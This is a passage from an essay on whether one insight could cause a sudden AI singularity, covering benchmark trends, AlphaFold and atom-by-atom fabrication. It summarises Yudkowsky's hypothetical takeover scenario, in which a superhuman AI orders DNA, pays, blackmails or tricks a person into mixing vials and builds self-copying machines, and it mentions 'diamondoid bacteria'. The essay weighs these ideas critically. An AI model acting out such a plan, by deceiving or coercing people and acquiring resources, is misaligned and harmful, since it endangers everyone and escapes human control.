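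Progress also became faster. Epoch AI's straight-line fit for record-setting models without reasoning rises by 6 points a year, while its fit for those with reasoning rises by 14. The jump is the gap between the two lines in mid-September 2024, about 4.7 points. After about seven months, the faster pace had added more to the gap than the jump had. If the non-reasoning line had continued to September 2026, it would have been about 20 points below the reasoning line, with roughly three-quarters of that gap due to the faster pace.

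Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this interpretation on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. One was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, like a mathematical singularity. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best overall, with the line for reasoning models starting with a jump and rising two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the shape of the trend remains uncertain. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

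So o1 looks like a small jump followed by a lasting rise in the rate of progress, but it is less clear that one idea caused the rise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum discussion, notes that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete also seems to have started growing faster before o1-preview, in February or March 2024. Several models without built-in reasoning fit the faster trend.

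The index offers some support for these doubts. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the best score by a model without reasoning rose from 130.0 to 137.6, or about 11 points a year. That was much faster than before, even though these models lacked the feature that supposedly explains the acceleration. The reasoning models themselves combined several changes, including more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer.

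The faster pace may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that it will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computation. Developers can quickly multiply a small share without buying many more chips, but they can't do the same with a large one. The index hadn't slowed by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, compared with 162.0 on the trend line.

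### Why one benchmark can leap

Single benchmarks often make progress look much more sudden. A recent example is the set of puzzle games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

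Here is how three models released over the next few months did on the benchmark and on Epoch's index.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 161.6 |

The benchmark score rose about 75-fold from the first model to the last, while the index rose by 2.9 points, slightly less than its trend would predict for three months. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same testing rules, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

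One reason is that scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. In the kind of model that Epoch AI uses to combine maths tests, the chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. While θ is far below b, even a large gain in ability barely changes the score. Near b, a small gain changes it a lot.

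If the ARC-AGI-3 scores followed this formula with a equal to 1, the step from 0.4% to 7.8% would take about 3.0 units of ability, the step to 30.2% would take 1.6 and the step to 62.7% would take 1.4. So the last step would raise the score the most, although it would need the smallest gain in ability. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fit the formula exactly, because it also scores efficiency, but ARC Prize did find something close to a threshold. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

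The index moves less because it averages many benchmarks, most of which are not at their steepest point at the same time. But its smoothness also comes partly from how Epoch builds it. The forum post *General capability* compares the index with IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of a point on both scales. A steady rise of 14 points a year therefore doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily.

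The other reason for the leap is the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again and again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model's weights.

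OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

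The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a very large rise in two months. Many people instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but doesn't claim it has reached human-level general intelligence. TNW reports that Astra initially scored the same as the model it replaced on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm moved to a harder version of that index the next day.

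The harness results give some support to the argument for a sudden singularity, because they show that a minor change to ordinary software can release a lot of ability that a model already has. But OpenAI was already using both settings in its own products, so its customers gained nothing new when the benchmark score tripled.

### Hanson's argument from citations

In 1998, Hanson based his case for many little insights on how much an expert has to learn. He later proposed a way to test it in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*. He calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few big packages, and he accepts that this sometimes happens. He asks whether AI is lumpier than other fields. If it is, a team that finds one big lump might get far ahead of everyone else.

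Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress comes in big jumps. This 2017 DeepMind program discarded all human knowledge of Go, learned by playing against itself, and became stronger than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big jump shouldn't much change our estimate of how common such jumps are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how common big earthquakes are. He said two big jumps in a row would impress him more.

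Hanson suggested looking at citations, the references that researchers make to earlier papers, because bigger advances tend to attract more of them. If we divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines, with a small number of papers far above the average. Hanson reasoned that if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He predicted that they would fit the common curve, but gave no figures for machine learning.

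Citations measure attention, not the size of an advance. According to the study Hanson quotes, a paper becomes more likely to attract citations as it accumulates them. Two equally good papers can therefore end up with very different totals, and every field could show much the same curve, however large its advances are. Hanson considered a related objection, that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size, but he thought this unlikely. Citations also miss work that companies keep secret. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that AI research works very differently from other sciences, which makes comparisons between fields less reliable.

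Gundlach and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they measured how much ideas improved efficiency instead of how often people cited them. Their results count against Hanson, since a single change of architecture accounts for most of the gain they could explain. But even a large idea doesn't necessarily give one team a lasting lead. Google published the transformer, and its rivals built on it. OpenAI revealed much less about o1, yet four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored about four points higher on Epoch AI's index.

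According to The Decoder, the full version of o1 led that index for just over three months, the longest lead since GPT-4's. Since February 2024, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. Among the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra only matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Zvi reports in *AI #195*.

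## Could one insight in protein engineering be enough?

Proteins do most of the chemical and mechanical work in living cells. Some speed up reactions, some carry loads and some act as motors. Each starts as a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds, and a gene specifies their order. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. A line of text can therefore specify a protein. Anyone who writes a new sequence can email it to a company that makes the matching DNA, and bacteria carrying that DNA will usually produce the protein.

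If the hard part of protein engineering is finding the right amino acid sequence, it looks like a software problem that one insight might solve. Protein engineering is also the field where AI research has come closest to testing whether one insight could be enough.

### From folding to molecular machines

Drexler's *Molecular engineering* (1981) proposed proteins as the first tools for building things to atomic precision. Engineers would design proteins that assemble themselves into larger machines, much as more than 50 protein molecules form a ribosome, the cell's protein factory. These machines would hold reactive molecules in position and join them, and would then use tougher materials to build a second generation of machines that wouldn't need water or moderate temperatures to work. One product could be computers with at least 10¹⁵ active elements per cubic centimetre, so this route might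 eventually lead to greater intelligence.

In 1981 Drexler argued that designing a new protein that folds predictably is easier than predicting how a natural one folds. Chemists couldn't yet make such predictions, which had seemed to rule out design. Natural selection keeps any protein that folds reliably, even if it is barely stable and chemists can't predict its shape, but an engineer can choose sequences whose folding is easy to predict. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, an engineer would have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. By 1988 he could point to alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch although nobody had yet solved the prediction problem. Its folded shape was stable by 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size.

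Drexler didn't claim that any of this would be quick. He wrote that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort it would take. The speed comes from a scenario that Yudkowsky (2008) described in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*:

1. A superhuman AI solves protein folding well enough to design proteins that do specific jobs together.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which promised delivery within 72 hours.
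3. It pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the vials it has ordered.
4. The proteins form a primitive machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker.
5. That machine builds better ones, and eventually machines that can copy themselves.

Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding. He presented the scenario as something he had thought up, not as a forecast, and suggested that a much faster mind would find a better plan.

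The first step involves both predicting the shape of a given protein and designing many new proteins that work together. These are very different tasks, and AI has largely achieved shape prediction.

### The CASP contest

Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, competitors typically get three weeks to predict unreleased structures that laboratories have recently worked out or are still working out. A program therefore can't succeed by memorising the answers.

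The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, it is

(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within one ångström of its true position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom. If the four percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. Random guesses get about 20, a roughly correct overall shape gets about 50, and a score above 90 means that nearly all the details are right.

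The scores below come from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* and AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020).

| Contest | Best median score, all proteins | Best score, hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | not reported |
| 2002 | About 60 | not reported |
| 2016 | About 60 | About 40 |
| 2018 | More than 10% above the previous best | Under 60 |
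| 2020 | 92.4 | 87.0 |

DeepMind's program AlphaFold won the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold2 won in 2020. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, another competitor estimated that the first program had delivered about 1.8 times the recent average gain per contest. That is about 3.6 years of progress in two years, which put AlphaFold about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. But the trend was itself new, since scores on the hardest proteins had been almost flat for about ten years before 2012.

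The size of the 2020 jump depends heavily on which trend is the baseline. On the hardest proteins, the best score rose by at least 27 points in two years, after rising by less than 20 in the previous two. At the earlier pace, AlphaFold2 was only about a year ahead. But the median for all proteins rose by only about 13 points between 1994 and 2016, and then by about 32 in four years. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about 55 years, so by 2020 the field was roughly 50 years ahead, which AI Impacts would call a moderate jump.

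Expert expectations are a more useful measure. In 2022 the same competitor had expected a median between 70 and 90, and thought scores above 90 for most proteins would not come until the late 2020s. By that standard AlphaFold2 arrived seven to nine years early. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* adds that the next best group in 2020 was about where the old forecast would have put it, which suggests that the rest of the field was still on trend. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recalls that during the judging, one assessor said the then-unknown group behind AlphaFold2 was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". AlphaFold2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets.

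### Was AlphaFold one insight?

Researchers already knew the central clue that AlphaFold used. If two amino acids tend to change together across many related proteins, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* describes a decade of slow work towards this idea before AlphaFold's apparently sudden success in 2020.

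Earlier programs mostly used the clue to predict whether two amino acids were in contact. The 2018 AlphaFold predicted how likely each possible distance between them was. It turned those probabilities into a smooth score for how plausible a shape was, then adjusted the shape step by step to improve the score. DeepMind's team had tried more complicated ways of folding the chain and discovered halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough. Another researcher, Jinbo Xu, had independently begun predicting distances. According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, about half of the program's improvement came from simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering, and the team probably would not have found the ideas without the people and computers to try many others quickly.

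AlphaFold2 changed much more. It used attention, the calculation behind the transformer, to choose which related sequences to examine, instead of summarising them in advance. It made a rough prediction, used that to choose sequences again, and repeated this. DeepMind also trained the program as a single system, so training could use an error in the final shape to correct every earlier stage.

AlphaFold is good evidence that software can improve much faster than experts forecast. It is weaker evidence that one insight can be enough, because it needed several ideas working together and was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Deep learning has had less success with RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into complex shapes. In the 2024 contest, the best deep-learning methods for RNA still did no better than traditional ones, and almost all predictions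 were poor unless a similar structure was available to copy. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think the most likely reason is that far fewer RNA structures exist to train on.

The same paper, by the contest's organisers, reports almost no further gain for single protein chains since 2022. Most predictions already agree with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. Predicting how proteins fit together took longer. The success rate rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, but accuracy still seems to fall short of experiments. Antibodies attached to their targets remain difficult, probably because the two proteins didn't evolve together and so lack the evolutionary clues that programs usually use. Programs also struggle with proteins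 that switch between several shapes, and AlphaFold doesn't explain the folding process.

### The argument from computational complexity

Protein folding also appears in an argument against any sudden singularity. Ramez Naam, a writer and technologist, used it as an example of a problem whose difficulty rises much faster than its size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his argument at length. Naam starts with the simulation of molecules, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the work for a molecule twice as large.

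Naam suspected that designing intelligence was similar. Suppose that a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2, and that the difficulty of a design rises with the square of the intelligence it produces. The machine has twice the team's ability, but this lets it reach a level only √2 times as high in the same time. If Iₙ is the intelligence of one generation, the next is

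Iₙ₊₁ = 2√Iₙ.

The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4 without passing it. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last. Naam concluded that almost any faster rise in difficulty prevents runaway growth.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this kind of argument needs a chain of premises, most of them doubtful. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is famously hard, but researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Gwern also objected that Naam's calculation holds the machine's resources fixed, when a capable AI could obtain more computers.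 He added that a slight advantage in ability can bring a large reward.

AlphaFold bears out Gwern's point about worst cases. In standard mathematical models, folding is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every possible sequence. AlphaFold works without such a method by predicting approximate shapes for proteins that living things use, and it learns from known examples instead of simulating the physics.

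*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* makes a fair objection from complexity theory. Evolution had billions of years to find sequences that fold, so its success doesn't show that folding is easy in general. But neither biologists nor Drexler's engineer has to solve the general problem, because biologists study the proteins that exist and the engineer deliberately picks easy sequences.

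That leaves Naam's conclusion about self-improving AI open. AlphaFold shows that a problem can be intractable in theory and manageable in practice, but it does not show that designing better AI is such a problem. The equation above holds only if difficulty rises with the square, and Naam supported that assumption with an analogy rather than a measurement.

### From predicted shapes to working proteins

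Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that DeepMind and its users have made more than 200 million predictions with AlphaFold, each taking minutes or hours where an experiment might take months or years. By the time DeepMind dissolved the dedicated team in 2026, other groups had reproduced and extended much of its work.

The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted new experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate, although the program might have been expected to reduce the number of experiments. This association may not be causal, because unusually productive laboratories may have been the first to adopt the program. But good predictions do make some experiments easier to interpret and suggest new ones. The study links 550,000 publications to AlphaFold2 directly or indirectly,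 and estimates that 218,000 articles used it in some way in their methods.

Protein design has improved quickly too. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that 19% of the binders it designed with a program called RFdiffusion worked in the laboratory, roughly a hundred times the rate of its older method. Success rates reported in 2025 for another program, BindCraft, ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

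A higher success rate replaces a great many experiments. If each design works with probability p, the number of designs n needed for a 95% chance of at least one success satisfies

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.95.

At a 19% success rate, a laboratory needs to test about 15 designs, compared with about 1,600 at a hundredth of that rate. But attaching to a target is one of the simpler things a protein can do, and proteins that drive a chemical reaction or move in a controlled way need more than a good fit.

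Drexler now sees a route reopening, as the title of his essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* indicates. But single binders are a long way from a machine that builds other machines, and none of these success rates measures progress toward such a machine.

Medicine provides a longer record of what happens after the design stage. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine based on a protein particle that the University of Washington had designed by computer, though with older methods. Developing and approving the vaccine took about two years, even though the pandemic gave developers and regulators strong reasons to hurry.

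Most AI-designed drugs that have reached patients are small molecules, not proteins. Jayatunga and colleagues found that, up to the end of 2023, AI-designed drugs had passed 80–90% of their first-phase trials, which mainly test safety. This was better than the industry's usual rate. Only about ten had reached the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to help, and about 40% of those succeeded, which was about average. The most prominent later result came in 2025 from rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a lung disease. Patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so larger trials were needed. AI seems to be good at finding molecules that are safe to test, but it isn't yet clear that it is better than other methods at finding ones that work.

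### What a further insight would have to change

Testing a protein design requires a supplier to make the DNA, cells to grow and produce the protein, and somebody to purify it and measure what it does. These steps take days or weeks, and robots can run many of them in parallel. Clinical trials take years because diseases develop slowly and researchers need enough patients to tell a real benefit from chance. A better protein model would not shorten the two years it takes to measure two-year survival.

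However, clinical trials matter only for medicine. The machine in Yudkowsky's beaker doesn't need to be tested on patients or approved by a regulator, so synthesis and laboratory testing are what limit his scenario. How much these limits matter depends on how often a design works the first time.

Suppose the machine needs 50 different proteins, about as many as a ribosome has. If each design had a 99% chance of working, all 50 would work at the first attempt about 60% of the time. At 90%, that chance would fall to about one in 200. At the 19% that Baker's group achieved for binders, one design per protein would almost certainly not be enough, but the AI could order 33 versions of each, or 1,650 designs in total. It would then have about a 95% chance of getting at least one working version of every protein. A well-equipped laboratory could handle that many designs, but somebody would have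 to test them all and then test whether the successful ones worked together, so one helper with some vials could no longer carry out the plan in a week.

A decisive insight would therefore have to let engineers predict a protein's function the way AlphaFold predicts its shape. That includes how the protein moves, what it attaches to, how fast it drives a reaction and what it does in a crowded mixture of other molecules. The predictions would also have to be reliable enough for engineers to skip most rounds of testing. The 2024 CASP results show that AI is still weak at several of these tasks, and there are far fewer training data than there were for single shapes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues see promise in combining deep learning with older physics-based methods, and they expect much more data on how small molecules attach to proteins. Collecting those data takes experiments, so a sudden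 leap would need an idea that gets far more out of the existing data or replaces them with accurate simulation.

Believers in a sudden leap can answer that AlphaFold was one. In 2018 one well-informed competitor thought the accuracy it eventually reached was a decade away, but it took two years. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that predictions are now sometimes good enough to correct small errors in experimental structures, so in this one task software has replaced much of the laboratory work. If the same happened for predicting function, engineers could do without most of their experiments, which would change biology enormously. It would bring on a singularity only if the proteins then led to machines that build better machines, and that depends on how hard it is to place atoms where an engineer wants them.

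## Could one insight in placing atoms be enough?

Researchers have been able to put single atoms where they want them for more than 35 years. They use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) above a surface. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current drops about tenfold for every extra tenth of a nanometre, so the microscope can map individual atoms by tracking the current. If the operator lowers the tip a little further, the tip can drag an atom sideways. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, working at IBM, reported that they had used this method to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel.

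Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the letters stayed in place only because the nickel was at about 4 kelvin. A machine needs strong chemical bonds between its atoms, and those are much harder to make one at a time.

### What microscopes can build now

One obstacle is the tip, which manipulates atoms with its own last few atoms. Operators often don't know how those are arranged, and the arrangement can change without warning. Software can partly make up for this. *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* (Chen, Aapro and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learned by trial and error to move silver atoms across a silver surface. With route-planning software added, the program could assemble patterns without an operator. But silver atoms slide across silver fairly easily, so this wasn't a way to build strong structures.

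CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, approached the problem by swapping the roles of the microscope's probe and the surface facing it. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that ends in a flat, clean silicon crystal, where the structure is built. Tall molecules stand on the opposite surface and act as the tips. Chemists make these molecules to a known design, and when one is used up, the microscope moves to the next.

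Each molecule is a rigid cage on three legs. At the top, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine cap. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, place the carbon like this:

1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the probe's hydrogen-covered silicon, which leaves two reactive sites.
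2. They use a voltage to knock the iodine off a molecule and expose its carbon pair.
3. They switch the voltage off, then move the probe towards the molecule and back, going half an ångström closer each time and taking a new image after each attempt.
4. When the probe gets close enough, the carbon bonds to the silicon. As the probe retreats, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks and the pair stays on the silicon.

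In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon and designed a second one to remove silicon atoms. The table combines the results of all three papers. Every operation took place in an extremely good vacuum.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Transfer a carbon pair to bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
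| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Lengthen one pair to a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Lengthen the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
| Remove one silicon atom with the second molecule | 4 K and 77 K | 163 of 163 |

At these rates, all four steps needed to build two neighbouring four-carbon chains would succeed in about 70% of attempts. The largest carbon pattern that Cowie and colleagues show is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. IBM used about twice as many atoms in 1990, but the carbon atoms have strong bonds, and pairs placed this way last for days to weeks in the microscope.

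All three papers are preprints from a company that hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues consider their data proprietary, though academics can ask to see it. The counts also depend on how the researchers interpret their images. Still, the results are the best evidence so far that people can build strongly bonded structures a few atoms at a time.

### Why an assembler would have to copy itself

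A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A machine that placed one atom per second would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to assemble that gram, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

Drexler's solution was the molecular assembler, a proposed machine that follows a program to position molecules and build products, including copies of itself. Baum (2003) recalls in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Drexler, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, expected assemblers to build almost anything without pollution and to make it possible to colonise the solar system.

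Suppose an assembler contains a billion atoms and copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy does the same. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ assemblers, so they reach one gram when

2ᵏ × 10⁹ = 5 × 10²²,

which gives k ≈ 45.5. After 46 rounds, or just under 13 hours, the assemblers weigh more than a gram. Another 20 rounds would take five and a half hours and bring them to more than a tonne.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assembler copying itself. At a million atoms a second, a single assembler would need 1.6 billion years to build a gram.

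A copying time of 1,000 seconds isn't absurd. Some bacteria have about a hundred times as many atoms and can divide every 20 minutes. If one such bacterium and its descendants kept doubling without interruption, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Bacteria run out of food long before then, so we can infer little from a fast copying time about how much growth will occur.

### What the 13 hours leave out

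The calculation starts with a working assembler, which nobody has. Making the first one with Cowie and colleagues' method would be very slow. Even at one carbon pair a minute, with no mistakes, placing a billion atoms would take about 950 years. The assembler in the example works 30 million times faster.

It also has to work almost perfectly. If each atom has a probability p of going wrong, and a single error ruins the copy, the chance of a good copy with N atoms is

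q = (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

The working population then grows by a factor of 1 + q in each round instead of doubling. With a billion atoms and one error per billion placements, q is 37%, and the assemblers reach a gram in about 28 hours. If the error rate is ten times higher, q falls to 0.0045%, and they take about 22 years.

Today's error rate for placing a carbon pair on prepared silicon is about one in 15. The 163 perfect removals don't show that the error rate is tiny, because a method that failed 1% of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of producing the same run. To show directly that the error rate is no more than one in a billion, an engineer would need about three billion trials without a failure. A real assembler might work with a much higher error rate, though, if its design tolerated some errors or if it built small parts and discarded the bad ones before joining them.

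Raw materials and energy matter too. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that set out in the early 2000s to develop a desktop factory of this kind, lists simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or acetylene as the main input, plus electricity and cooling. In the example, the supply of all these would have to double every 17 minutes.

The heat would be easy to remove at first. Barrera and colleagues calculate that moving one hydrogen atom from silicon to carbon releases about 2 electronvolts. If placing a carbon atom released the same amount, the assemblers would give off about 8 watts while they grew from half a gram to a gram in 1,000 seconds. Growing from half a tonne to a tonne in the same time would produce about 8 megawatts. If the work still had to happen at 4 kelvin, the refrigerator would need at least 70 times as much power as the heat it removed.

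Finally, the calculation assumes a finished design. Somebody has to decide where the billion atoms go, and the resulting machine needs moving parts, a control system and a way to bring in and hold molecules. It must also be able to build every one of its own parts.

### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He made his case in *Scientific American* in 2001 and then argued about it with Drexler in letters that Baum presents in full.

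Smalley's first objection was that an assembler would need a finger to control each of the many atoms involved in a reaction. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms would stick to them. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already work without them. He said an assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, and the bonds within the molecule would keep its other atoms in place.

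Drexler was right that a tool doesn't have to grip atoms one by one. In the Ottawa experiments, a single bond held the carbon pair. But stickiness is a problem, because on bare silicon the molecule carrying the pair often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving the carbon behind.

Smalley then accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, which the Foresight Institute treated as a concession. But he added that enzymes work only in water and so can't make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials that modern technology needs. He wanted to know whether Drexler had a way to do equally precise chemistry without water. Drexler replied that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Tiny conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, as liquid and random motion do in ordinary chemistry.

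In a 2004 letter included in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. That is weak evidence against the claim, since few scientists had any reason to take a side. The recent experiments are much better evidence because they produce chosen bonds in a vacuum without anything like an enzyme.

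Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but his most serious objection was that it would usually be the wrong one. He compared this to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. The atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and a robot arm can steer only a few of their possible movements. He expected the list of reactions that work reliably to be "very, very short".

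Drexler thought exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction still went wrong, a chemist could change the angle, the neighbouring atoms or the target. He predicted a million steps a second with the reliability of a computer's switches, citing calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

So far, experiments support part of each man's argument. Chemists can adjust the conditions, as Drexler said. When Blue and colleagues replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, the molecule removed silicon every time and never left carbon behind. But the table still lists very few reactions, and their speed and reliability are far below what Drexler predicted.

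Smalley also asked how an assembler would detect mistakes and replace damaged parts. Drexler, the best-known believer in assemblers, answered that these were problems of systems engineering, which factories solve with computers, conveyors and spare capacity. By then he was proposing desktop factories that could build more factories, rather than swarms of free-roaming robots. He wrote that building them would take "a multistage systems engineering effort" that uncoordinated science projects couldn't achieve, so he didn't expect assemblers to follow from one insight.

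### Later assessments

The US National Academies reviewed the question at the request of Congress. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of that review, found no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. It estimated that industry might do so in about 40 years if the smallest features on chips kept halving every five years. It also noted an exception to Smalley's rule about water: the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment. The chapter didn't accept Smalley's verdict of impossibility, but it didn't endorse Drexler's predictions either.

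But the committee wrote that the eventual error rates, speed and energy efficiency of molecular factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but almost nobody had demonstrated the key steps. Engineers could model the necessary parts on a computer but couldn't build them, because the tools to do so didn't exist. The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, a fairly generous comparison. Tsiolkovsky was right that rockets could reach space, but the first satellite flew 54 years later.

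A computational physicist who writes as titotal was more sceptical. Yudkowsky had suggested that a hostile AI could kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) investigated how close anyone had come to making them. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to assemble complex structures with many tools in parallel by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, it had published only theoretical or computational work and had never put even a few carbon atoms on diamond.

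One of its simulations shows why. A tool carries a carbon pair to a diamond surface, where the pair bonds. The pair is then attached to both, so the tool may take it away again when it pulls back. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand and to the wall, then tearing your hand away. The better of two simulated designs failed four times out of five. A later paper from the same programme claimed that the tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

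The group's only experimental team never got far enough to test this. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few blurred images. Diamond is so hard that whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to restore it on a metal sample and then bring it back. They switched to silicon and made better progress.

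titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead" but might revive with a new technique. It revived within about two years. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who led the Nanofactory Collaboration, are among the authors of all three Ottawa papers. Those papers show carbon placement that works much more often than the 2023 essay would have led readers to expect, though on silicon, which Moriarty had also found easier. They don't put Yudkowsky's machines within reach, because a pattern of 18 atoms has no moving parts and can't build anything.

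### One insight or many

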